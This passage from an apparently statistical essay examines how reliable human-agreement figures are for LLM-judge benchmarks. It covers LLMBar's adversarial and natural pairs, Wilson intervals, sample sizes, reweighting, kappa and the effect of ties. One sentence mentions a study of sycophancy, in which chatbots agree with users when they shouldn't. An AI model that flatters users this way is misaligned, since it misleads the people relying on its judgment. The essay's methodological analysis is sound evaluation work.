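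Calculated the same way, the scores of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, were 87.6% and 89.5% over all 419 pairs, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 without and with reasoning, respectively. So little improvement in two years would be surprising, and a difference in the prompts may hide some of the progress. Subramanian told judges to put factual correctness first and instruction following second. Under the LLMBar rules, instruction following comes first, and an output should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for.

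Such rules matter much more on the adversarial subset. When Zeng and colleagues added their rules to GPT-4's simple prompt, its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 95.5% on natural pairs and from 73.1% to 80.8% on adversarial ones. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the natural subset and by 14.3 on the adversarial one, but rose from 79.8% to 83.7% on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's general preferences. So an adversarial score partly measures whether the judge's prompt specifies which standard to apply.

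### One score from two subsets

A single score over all 419 pairs mostly reflects performance on the adversarial pairs, which make up 76% of the total. GPT-3.5 Turbo would get 47% on this mix, slightly worse than guessing. With 319 natural pairs and 100 adversarial ones, the same judge would get 71%.

The mix of pairs can also decide which judge comes first. GPT-4o beats o1-mini by 5 points on the natural subset and loses by 4.1 on the adversarial one, so it would lead overall only if fewer than about 55% of the pairs were adversarial. The benchmark's 319 adversarial and 100 natural pairs reflect how many usable pairs each method produced and how much work the curators put in, not how often each kind comes up in use. A developer who expects mostly ordinary pairs should therefore look at the two scores separately. These gaps amount to only about 5 natural pairs and 13 adversarial ones, though,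 so some of the difference could be chance.

### Hard for a model, clear to a person

The experts who checked LLMBar agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs in their sample and 90% of the natural ones, even though the adversarial pairs were chosen to mislead a model. The sample is too small to show that the difference is real, but the way the curators built the pairs could plausibly explain it.

In most adversarial pairs, the worse output has one large, deliberate fault. Once a reader notices that the user gave a side length of 4, there is little reason to disagree about which output is better. Liu and colleagues also find that the instructions average 27 words, against 53 in the natural subset, while the outputs are about twice as long. An expert who rereads the instruction before choosing has little to check, but the longer outputs can sway a judge drawn to detail.

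Natural pairs can be more open to interpretation. In one pair, the user wants an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. The gold label marks an output in which the chicken explores the shelves for new books as better than one in which it causes a disturbance and may be asked to leave. The curators considered the second output too realistic, but a reader might find asking a chicken to leave quite imaginative, and funnier.

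A pair is difficult for a model if the model tends to miss the gold label, and ambiguous for people if careful readers could reasonably choose either output. Adversarial filtering selects only for difficulty, because it uses no human votes. The hand check is supposed to remove ambiguous pairs. If both steps work, the remaining pairs have high human agreement and low model accuracy.

Other annotators might still find the adversarial pairs hard. Zeng and colleagues note that people, too, are often biased towards an engaging tone. Their experts knew they had to look past it.

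### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

Pan and colleagues built RubricEval from models' own outputs because they consider mismatches of this kind artificial, so results on them may not carry over to real use. The objection has force because the worse output in a Neighbor pair answers a different question. A current chatbot more often answers the right question but misses one requirement, as in the reply about hiking trails whose headers were bold but not italic or underlined. A judge could catch every answer to the wrong question in LLMBar and still overlook a missing underline.

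Liu and colleagues also used InstruSum, a set of summaries written to a user's specific requirements, and kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed. GPT-4o and the Nemotron reward model score almost the same on LLMBar's adversarial subset (84.5% and 84.6%), but on InstruSum GPT-4o scores 81.3% and Nemotron 69.3%. Nemotron's success on planted failures did not carry over to InstruSum, although the task differs in other ways too, most obviously in its inputs of more than 1,100 words.

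Selection is still a problem with real outputs. RubricEval's hard subset contains only items on which four models kept disagreeing, so at least one of them was wrong about each item when Pan and colleagues selected it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is 56.0% on this subset and 84.4% on the easy subset, where the four models came to agree. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4o would be wrong on ordinary outputs.

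Planted failures help separate following the instruction from writing well. In natural pairs, the output that follows the instruction is often also the better written one, so a judge can score well on style alone. One of AlpacaFarm's reward models, trained on human preferences, chose the better output in 70% of LLMBar's natural pairs, which suggests a mediocre but usable judge. It averaged 38% on the adversarial groups, which suggests that much of its success on natural pairs came from something other than checking the instruction.

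But a judge could also do well on planted failures without reading the instruction, by preferring the less polished response. A second AlpacaFarm reward model, trained on preferences from language models, scored 17.9% on Neighbor. Reversing all its choices would give 82.1%, higher than GPT-4's score with either the simple prompt (64.2%) or the added rules (78.7%). The reversed model would score only 32% on the natural subset, which would reveal the shortcut.

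## How much does a small double-labelled sample reveal?

LLMBar's 94% agreement rate comes from 80 of its 419 pairs. Zeng and colleagues drew the 80 at random and gave each to two co-authors who had not helped curate the benchmark. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 natural pairs and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, or 75 of 80 overall. Eight disagreements instead of five would have lowered the rate to 90%.

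Zeng and colleagues give the counts, so readers can calculate how precise the rate is. Many papers don't report enough to do this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from computational linguistics papers. For 1,103 of the roughly 1,900 tasks from 2022 to 2025, the papers named no measure of agreement, although some of these tasks had only one annotator. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

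### The range around 94%

The sample estimates how often the same annotators would have agreed if they had labelled all 419 pairs. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that rate. If someone drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the natural pairs it runs from 77% to 103%, and no agreement rate can exceed 100%. Had the annotators agreed on all 20, it would have run from 100% to 100%, as if 20 pairs could rule out any disagreement on the other 80. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for this reason:

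[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the natural pairs, p is 0.9 and n is 20. The numerator is 0.996 ± 0.163 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%. With 20 agreements out of 20, it would have run from 84% to 100%.

| Pairs | Agreed | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Adversarial | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86% to 98% |
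| All | 75 of 80 | 94% | 86% to 97% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level even with far fewer questions. *Position* recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small samples.

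The sample is large enough to support Zeng and colleagues' main comparison. Even 86% agreement is far above the 66% and 63% they cite for AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, although those studies measured agreement differently. The sample is less useful for estimating how many LLMBar pairs two careful readers would disagree on, which could be about 11 in the whole benchmark (at 97% agreement) or about 58 (at 86%). These counts do not account for chance agreement or show whether the annotators were right when they agreed.

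The sample also can't show that people agree more on adversarial pairs than on natural ones. The observed gap is five points, and a single natural pair changes the agreement rate on natural pairs by that much. If the five disagreements had fallen at random among the 80 pairs, two or more would have been among the 20 natural ones about 37% of the time. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a method for comparing two proportions, gives a range for the true gap from 25 points in favour of the adversarial pairs to 6 points in favour of the natural ones.

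A bigger sample would help only up to a point, because LLMBar has just 100 natural pairs. Researchers would normally need about 435 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 90% and 95% agreement. If two annotators labelled all 419 pairs, they would learn their exact agreement on each subset, but they would still have only weak evidence about whether natural pairs in general are harder to agree on.

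### How many pairs would be enough?

Suppose a benchmark's makers expect about 94% agreement and want a margin of error of three points either way. The usual formula for the sample size is

n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/m² = 1.96² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 0.03² ≈ 241,

where m is the margin. This assumes that the sample is a tiny part of a very large collection. In LLMBar, 241 pairs would be more than half the benchmark, which leaves much less to estimate. Correcting for a population of N = 419 pairs gives

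n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N) ≈ 153.

That is 73 more pairs than Zeng and colleagues double-labelled. Achieving a margin of three points for each subset separately would require double-labelling about 80 natural pairs and 124 adversarial ones, nearly half the benchmark.

A claim about agreement on these particular 419 pairs needs only 153 double-labelled pairs. A claim about all the pairs that the same curators might produce by the same methods needs the full 241, because the 419 are then themselves a sample. The correction narrows the overall interval for Zeng and colleagues' check only slightly, from 86–97% to about 87–97%.

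*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users when they shouldn't, includes a check of roughly this size. Three annotators judged whether each of 299 responses was sycophantic. All three gave a yes or no for 297 of them, agreeing unanimously on 269 and splitting two to one on 28. A unanimous item contains three agreeing pairs of annotators and a split item contains one, so the average agreement between two annotators is (269 × 3 + 28) / (297 × 3), or 93.7%. This is almost the same as LLMBar's rate, but more precise. If two annotators agreed on that share of 297 items, the Wilson interval would be about 90% to 96%, roughly half as wide as LLMBar's.

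### Which pairs to label twice

In a simple random sample, like LLMBar's, every pair has the same chance of selection, so the agreement rate in the sample directly estimates the rate in the benchmark. But small groups contribute few items. LLMBar's natural pairs make up 24% of the benchmark and 25% of the sample, which is only 20 pairs.

A stratified sample fixes the number of pairs from each group in advance. With 40 natural and 40 adversarial pairs and the same agreement rates, the interval for the natural subset would shrink from 70–97% to about 77–96%. The plain average would be 92.5%, which is too low for the whole benchmark because the sample overrepresents natural pairs. Weighting each group by its real size gives (100 × 90% + 319 × 95%) / 419 ≈ 93.8%.

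Researchers often stratify the sample they use to check a judge, since a random sample may contain few borderline cases. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 135 items for each kind of score. The sample included 15 items from each of nine models, spread as evenly as possible across the levels the judge had assigned. The item sheets hid the model's name and the judge's label. The researchers warn that the statistics describe the judge's reliability on this sample, not its average agreement over the benchmark's raw output.

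A third approach is to send people the items on which models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) measures disagreement by normalised vote entropy, which is 0 when every model gives the same label and 1 when every model gives a different one. In a panel of four, a two-two split scores 0.5. This directs experts to items that may need a clearer rule, but the researchers note that a label's disagreement score doesn't show that the label is wrong. Models can also agree on a wrong label, and a sample of only disputed items would miss it.

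Targeting creates a further problem if the same model later takes the test. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark for inferring facts about speakers from text, deliberately included many items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels. People then relabelled the selected items without seeing the model's answers. *WhoSaidIt* cautions that Claude's scores on the benchmark need careful interpretation because its predictions helped to select the items. Agreement between people on such a selection would also be a poor guide to agreement on the original data, unless the researchers knew how much each kind of item had been over-represented.

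### What reweighting can change

*COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026) is a case where the weights are known and matter a great deal. It labels all 4,233,923 examples in OpenOrca, a collection of requests and responses for training language models. A response is compliant if it attempts the request, even badly, and noncompliant if it withholds what the user asked for. A language model, LongCat-2.0, judged every example five times. Glass then labelled 450 examples by hand, 150 from each of three groups, without seeing the model's votes.

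| The judge's five votes | Share of the corpus | Examples labelled by hand | Judge matched the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliant | 94.75% | 150 | 97.3% |
| Split (majority vote used) | 3.97% | 150 | 63.3% |
| All noncompliant | 1.28% | 150 | 86.7% |

Over the 300 examples with unanimous votes, the judge matched the human label 92.0% of the time. But the sample was designed to contain many noncompliant responses. Half of its examples came from the noncompliant group, which makes up only 1.3% of the unanimous examples in the corpus. Weighting each group by its share of those unanimous examples gives an agreement of 0.987 × 97.3% + 0.013 × 86.7%, or about 97.2%, with a 95% interval of 94.5% to 99.2%. This weighted figure describes what a user of the corpus would typically find.

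The majority label is clearly unreliable when one or two of the judge's five passes call a response noncompliant. It matched the human label 44.7% of the time when one pass did and 39.5% when two did. Each figure comes from just 38 examples, so the judge may be no worse than a coin toss in these cases. Split votes are rare and barely lower the average, so the majority label still matches the human label on an estimated 95.7% of the whole corpus.

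Reweighting can also lower a figure, sometimes drastically. Glass marked 134 of the 300 unanimous examples as noncompliant, and the judge had flagged 130 of them, a recall of 97.0%. The other four were among the 150 that the judge had unanimously called compliant. About four million examples in the corpus belong to that unanimously compliant group, so the same rate implies about 107,000 missed cases. With roughly 47,000 correctly found, the estimated recall falls to 30.4%.

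That estimate is very uncertain, as Glass and Miron acknowledge. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 150 runs from about 1.0% to 6.7%, which would put the number of missed cases between 42,000 and 267,000. Recall could be from about 15% to 53%, even before allowing for error in the other group. They conclude only that their noncompliance labels cover part of the noncompliance in the corpus, and do not estimate how much. Cohen's kappa also fell, from 0.840 to 0.439, although raw agreement rose. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every response is compliant.

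The small human sample can also correct the judge's overall count. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does this with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) on the items that people labelled. On the unanimous part of OpenOrca, with each group weighted by its size, this raises the estimated share of noncompliant responses from 1.3% to about 3.8%. Almost all of the change comes from the four missed cases, so a larger human sample would help here too.

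### Would two other people agree as often?

LLMBar's interval accounts for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not for the choice of annotators. Even if Zeng and colleagues had double-labelled all 419 pairs, two other experts might have agreed at a higher or lower rate.

Agreement varies between pairs of people. For *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), an expert and two trained raters graded how relevant engineering documents were to a search. The three pairs agreed on 72.8%, 76.7% and 77.2% of items. Each figure comes from at least 300 items and has a margin of error of about five points, so sampling could explain the whole spread. But a team that hired only the first pair would have reported a rate about four points lower than a team that hired only the third.

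An annotator's habits also affect every item they label, so 80 labels from one person are less informative than single labels from 80 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect with 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. They repeatedly resampled the ratings to compare two simulated models, one deliberately made worse. When they drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody's habits carried over from one conversation to the next, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.) When they resampled whole people, along with everything each person had rated, the p-value rose to 0.045, which is weaker evidence of a difference.

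Safety ratings are more subjective than LLMBar's labels, so the effect there is probably smaller. This would be easy to check without collecting more labels. Instead of two people labelling 80 pairs, four people could label the same 40 pairs, which also takes 160 labels. That would allow six comparisons between annotators instead of one, though each would have a wider interval.

The annotators' connection to the project also matters, because LLMBar's annotators were authors who already knew the team's standard. Authors were the annotators in 10.5% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025 that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, up from 6.7% in the previous four years.

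Two recent studies included an annotator from outside the project. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), four authors and one external annotator rated 198 chatbot answers for helpfulness and technical language, with three ratings for each answer. Pairs that included the external annotator agreed at least as well as pairs of authors. For CompOrca, a volunteer with no previous exposure to the project received a codebook and 15 minutes of coaching, then relabelled 150 of the examples and agreed with Glass on 96.7%.

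These results suggest that an outsider can apply a team's rules about as consistently as its members do. They don't test whether the rules are valid, because the outsider in each study worked from the team's guide. Glass and Miron accept this limit, and note that the first author wrote both the codebook and the judge's prompt. Their codebook counts "the passage does not say" as noncompliance unless the request offers that answer as an option. Someone without the codebook might well call that reply honest and helpful.

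This second kind of test would be more informative for LLMBar. Its labels are meant to be objective, so the best testers are readers who have never heard the authors discuss what counts as following an instruction.

### Agreement before filtering

The 94% agreement rate is for the finished pairs, after the curators had dropped or rewritten candidates without a clear winner. The rate for the original candidates could have been much lower.

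A double-labelled sample of the finished pairs can't show how much two readers would have agreed on the candidates before filtering. Suppose the curators started with 200 natural candidates and kept 100, and that two readers would agree on 90% of the kept pairs and 60% of the dropped ones. Agreement on the original 200 would have been 75%. If the curators had instead started with 110 candidates and dropped only 10, with the same agreement rates for kept and dropped pairs, agreement before filtering would have been about 87%.

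CompOrca shows the effect with real data. On all 450 human-labelled examples, one pass of the judge matched the human label 83.3% of the time. Glass and Miron then dropped every example on which a second pass disagreed with the first, and did the same with the third, fourth and fifth passes. This left 388, 345, 318 and then 300 examples, while agreement rose to 87.6%, 89.6%, 91.5% and 92.0%. They write, "Repeated passes do not make labels better". The passes only identified the examples on which the judge was unstable, and removing those raised the average agreement.

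LLMBar's curators also rewrote pairs, so some of the gain in agreement reflects real improvements to the items. To separate this effect from that of filtering, the annotators would have had to label a random sample of candidates before the curators filtered or edited them, and then label the edited versions of the pairs that were kept.

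## How much of the agreement would arise by chance?

Two people who chose outputs by tossing coins would still agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa and similar statistics correct for this. Most of them have the form

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed raw agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Zeng and colleagues report no kappa or similar statistic for LLMBar. If chance agreement is 50%, their 75 agreements in 80 pairs give (0.9375 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.875.

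Nobody can observe chance agreement directly. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that researchers estimate it using a model of how people would have labelled the items without the agreement of interest, and that different models give different values.

### Five ideas of chance

Suppose annotator A chooses the first output in a fraction a of the pairs, and annotator B in a fraction b. Let p be the average of a and b, and let M be the total number of labels, which is 160 when two people label 80 pairs.

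| Statistic | Chance agreement with two possible labels | Idea of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | Each annotator labels at random, at their own usual rate |
| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | Both annotators label at random, at one shared rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1) | Two labels come at random from the pool of all labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Annotators guess on some items only, and on fewer when one label dominates |
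| PABAK | 1/2 | Both labels are equally likely |

Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Kappa differs from the older pi only in allowing each annotator to have different label frequencies, so the two are almost equal when those frequencies are similar. Alpha is almost equal to pi in large samples, but it also works with missing labels, more than two annotators, and labels for which some disagreements are larger than others.

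AC1 is based on Gwet's assumption that annotators were rarely guessing if nearly all their labels are the same, so its estimate of chance agreement is low in that case. Scott's model gives a high estimate, because two people who both use one label nearly all the time will often match by accident. With two possible labels, the two estimates always add up to 1.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 1/k for k labels, regardless of how often the annotators use each label. With two labels, PABAK equals 2Aₒ − 1, which is the raw agreement Aₒ on a different scale.

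### The same judgments in a different order

Zeng and colleagues' counts do not include how often the annotators chose the first or second output, so the split below is invented. In the first row, the outputs appear in random order, and in the second, the output with the gold label always comes first. The judgments are the same in both rows, and whenever the annotators agree with each other, they also agree with the gold label.

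| Order of the outputs | Both choose first | Both choose second | Only A chooses first | Only B chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38 | 37 | 3 | 2 |
| Gold output first | 75 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With the outputs in random order, A chooses the first output 41 times and B 40 times. Cohen's chance agreement is (41 × 40 + 39 × 40) / 80² = 0.5 and the observed agreement is 0.9375, so kappa is 0.875. After the outputs are sorted, A chooses the first output 78 times and B 77 times. The observed agreement is the same, but chance agreement rises to (78 × 77 + 2 × 3) / 80² = 0.939, slightly above it, so kappa is about −0.03.

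| Statistic | Random order | Gold output first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.875 | −0.031 |
| Scott's pi | 0.875 | −0.032 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.876 | −0.026 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| PABAK | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Kappa on output pairs therefore depends on which output is listed first, which is arbitrary. Reordering the outputs adds no information about the annotators. AC1 also changes, though less and in the opposite direction. Kappa is very unstable in the sorted file. If the annotators had both chosen the second output on just one of the 75 pairs they agreed on, kappa would be 0.25.

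In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language-model judges on RewardBench, whose standard loading script for such judges always puts the preferred response first. With that script, kappa was 0.000 for every judge, because observed agreement equals chance agreement when the human label is always "first". For example, a judge that chooses the first response 95% of the time has an observed agreement of 95% and a chance agreement of 95%. When they randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

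In the sorted file, choosing the second output means departing from the gold label. A kappa near zero therefore shows only that the two annotators did not depart from the gold label on the same pairs more often than chance would predict.

Sorting each pair by a suspected shortcut, such as length, can help show whether the shortcut explains the agreement. If two annotators ignore the instruction and each independently choose the longer output 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs. With the outputs in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. With the longer output always first, chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. The shared preference for length accounts for all their agreement above 50%, but the usual chance correction does not remove it when the order is random.

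When the order is random and ties are not allowed, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is close to 2Aₒ − 1 and adds almost no information beyond the raw agreement rate, Aₒ. The 86% to 97% confidence interval for LLMBar's agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72 to 0.95. The missing kappa therefore matters little, as long as readers know that the baseline is 50%.

### When one label really is rare

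Reordering can't balance the labels for single constraints, because "followed" and "not followed" have fixed meanings. If responses follow most constraints, chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even though the annotators nearly always agree. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem, now often called the kappa paradox, in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990).

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides an unusually complete example. The benchmark tests whether an assistant uses what it remembers about a user at the right times. In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford anything on offer in the first situation, but only the self-serve urn in the second. Two annotators independently checked 200 such pairs.

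| Question for the annotators | Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations make a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.7% | 0.728 |

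The question of which replies were acceptable had the most disagreement but the second-highest kappa. For the natural and answerable requests, one annotator accepted 397 of 400 and the other accepted 394. They never rejected the same request, so they agreed on 391 judgments, or 97.75%. Two people accepting requests at random at those rates would agree on 97.77%, so kappa is −0.010. Where both annotators gave the same answer every time, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

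The first question doesn't have this problem because the benchmark pairs a situation where each preference should apply with one where it should not, so the two labels are about equally common. Chance agreement is therefore near 50%, and three disagreements in 400 barely lower kappa.

The annotators accepted almost every request as natural and agreed on none of the nine rejections. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from −0.010 that they were careless about whether requests were natural, or from 97.75% that they can recognise an unnatural one. As Lu and colleagues write, agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

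How much chance agreement matters depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay empty, so when two engineers leave the same box empty, their agreement is useful. But if annotators have to name the animals in a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit, their agreement that it contains no other animal is of little use. Adding irrelevant animals to the list of options would raise raw agreement without making the difficult judgment any more reliable.

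Most labels can be correct even when kappa is low. Suppose 95% of constraints are followed and an annotator labels constraints at random, marking 95% of them as followed. About 90% of the labels would be correct. Artstein and Poesio (2008) discuss this case and accept that labels can be mostly accurate while the coefficient stays low. But such an annotator would catch only 5% of the broken constraints, and finding those is the main reason to check responses.

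### Does another statistic solve the problem?

When labels are skewed, researchers often switch to AC1 or PABAK, which stay high. Menzner and Leidner warn that both can be positive even when annotators label independently. For example, in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each gave the label "agree" to 95.0% of the pairs they checked, and matched on 90.4%. Random labelling at that rate would match on 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011, but AC1 was 0.894 and PABAK was 0.808.

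Those last two values are high, but random labelling at the same rate would score 0.895 and 0.81, so they provide no evidence that the raters were responding to the same features of the items. *BanTMedQA* reports all three statistics and does not claim high chance-corrected agreement.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) omits kappa because it can fall sharply on skewed labels. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of answers that were meant to have the same content, with one answer displaying more source information. They agreed on 184 pairs (92.0%), with a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. In 183 of those 184 pairs, both called the answers equivalent. If the labels are reduced to "equivalent" and "not equivalent", kappa would be between about 0.07 and 0.10. The check supports the claim that most of these pairs are equivalent, but it provides almost no evidence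 that the annotators would spot the same exceptions.

None of the five statistics is right for every purpose. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main statistic before they see the results, so they can't pick the most flattering one. They also recommend reporting the raw agreement, how common each label is, and at least one alternative statistic.

### What the two kappas of IF-RewardBench imply

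The annotators of IF-RewardBench agreed on 92% of constraints in the first round of labelling, with a kappa of 0.67. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

Aₑ = 1 − (1 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.76.

If both annotators marked constraints as followed equally often, each must have done so about 86% of the time. When one marked a constraint as broken, the other agreed in about 72% of cases, compared with about 95% when one marked it as followed. The 92% agreement is therefore mostly on constraints that both marked as followed.

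In the later review, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.87, which implies a chance agreement of only about 62%. Annotators would agree that often by chance if each marked about 74% of constraints as followed, which is close to the 74.6% that Wen and colleagues report for the finished benchmark. Broken constraints were apparently more common in the later material, probably because they had dropped responses that were not part of any preference.

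The change in the mix of labels would have raised kappa to about 0.79 even if raw agreement had stayed at 92%, so it may account for more than half of the increase from 0.67 to 0.87. Rounding error makes these estimates approximate, but it is too small to explain the fall in chance agreement from 0.76 to 0.62.

### Ties and the two figures for MT-Bench

Many preference studies let people call a tie, which adds a third label. Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties between equivalent outputs, ties on borderline pairs where people are reasonably unsure, and ties where the judge has missed a real difference in quality. An agreement rate does not distinguish these, and it changes a great deal depending on whether researchers count ties.

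This is why human agreement on MT-Bench is sometimes quoted as 63% and sometimes as 81%. Both figures come from Zheng and colleagues and describe votes on the first turn of each conversation.

| Votes counted | Human agreement | Number of votes | Random baseline | Agreement corrected with that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | 63% | 721 | 33% | 0.45 |
| Only votes for one output | 81% | 479 | 50% | 0.62 |

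On the second turn, the figures are 67% with ties and 82% without.

Zeng and colleagues quote MT-Bench's 63% agreement "against a random baseline of 50%", but that baseline is wrong because the 63% includes ties. It is right for AlpacaFarm's 66%, where workers had to choose one of two outputs. A 50% baseline would give MT-Bench a corrected agreement of only 0.26, making its annotators look much less reliable than they were.

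Neither figure is directly comparable with LLMBar's 94%, because LLMBar's annotators could not call a tie. In the 63% figure, a tie from one person and a slight preference from the other count as a disagreement. The 81% figure excludes every pair that either person called a tie, and those pairs are probably the hardest.

If each vote in the published table is a comparison between two people, they chose the same output in about 388 cases and opposite outputs in about 91. Both called a tie in about 66 cases. In the other 176, one called a tie and the other chose an output, which accounts for about two thirds of all disagreements.

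If everyone who called a tie had tossed a coin instead, agreement would have been about (388 + 121) / 721, or 71%, against a chance baseline of 50%. LLMBar's 94% is still far higher, so Zeng and colleagues' main point holds. The gap is about 23 points, compared with 31 points using the 63% figure and 13 using the 81% figure.

### Why does kappa fall so far below raw agreement for judges?

The same statistics can be used to compare a judge with human labels. Norman and colleagues did this for 21 judges and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 0.849. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell outputs apart.

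Balanced labels lower chance agreement. Two people who each choose the first output half the time agree by chance on 50% of pairs, while two who each choose it 90% of the time agree by chance on 82%. Norman and colleagues are therefore mistaken in attributing the large gap between MT-Bench's raw agreement (0.849) and kappa (0.511) to its balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement. With balanced two-way labels, that raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. With three balanced labels, and the chance agreement of one third that Norman and colleagues suggest, kappa would be about 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69.

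The other two benchmarks help locate the problem. JudgeBench contains pairs labeled for correctness, and RewardBench contains preferred and rejected responses. When two-way labels are balanced, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 1 minus the raw agreement.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Expected gap with balanced two-way labels | Mean gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
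| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The simple formula accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench, the only one of the three that Norman and colleagues list as having ties. They say their raw agreement excludes items where the human label is a tie, but mention no such exclusion for kappa, which they calculate with the standard formula. If kappa includes the ties, the two figures cover different sets of items, and the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

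A short calculation shows that this could account for the gap. About 21% of the human votes in Zheng and colleagues' counts were ties. Suppose that human labels on MT-Bench have the same share of ties, that the non-tie labels are split evenly between the two outputs, and that a judge never calls a tie. If the judge matches 84.9% of the non-tie labels, it matches 0.79 × 0.849, or 67%, of all labels. Chance agreement is 0.395, so kappa is about 0.46. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa is slightly higher, at 0.511, which would be expected if it sometimes called a tie when people did. For GPT-5.4-mini, which had the lowest raw agreement (0.788), the same calculation gives 0.38, and the reported kappa is 0.376.

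Ties therefore explain the low kappas much better than balanced labels do, although only the underlying data could confirm this. The low kappas may still reflect a real weakness, since a judge that never calls a tie is wrong whenever two outputs are equally good, but this is different from choosing the worse output. Norman and colleagues write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Readers could easily take this to mean that the judge is barely competent at picking winners, when a kappa calculated without ties would be about 0.70.

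### Verbal labels and what to report

Papers often describe these statistics in words, mostly taken from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", higher values "almost perfect" and negative values "poor". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Labels do not suddenly become safe to use at 0.80. Artstein and Poesio suggest 0.8 as a reasonable threshold if a project needs one, but doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose.

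Landis and Koch's labels become even less informative when researchers apply them to a statistic other than kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, applies them to PABAK and describes its agreement as "almost perfect". Agreement between the raters in *BanTMedQA* would be "almost perfect" by PABAK and "poor" by kappa. Sorting the file would change the hypothetical LLMBar annotators' agreement from "almost perfect" to "poor".

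Other researchers set their own thresholds for agreement. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between a judge and people. That threshold requires 85% raw agreement with two labels but only 80% with three. Wen and colleagues describe their kappas of 0.67 and 0.87 together as "almost perfect", although 0.67 is only "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

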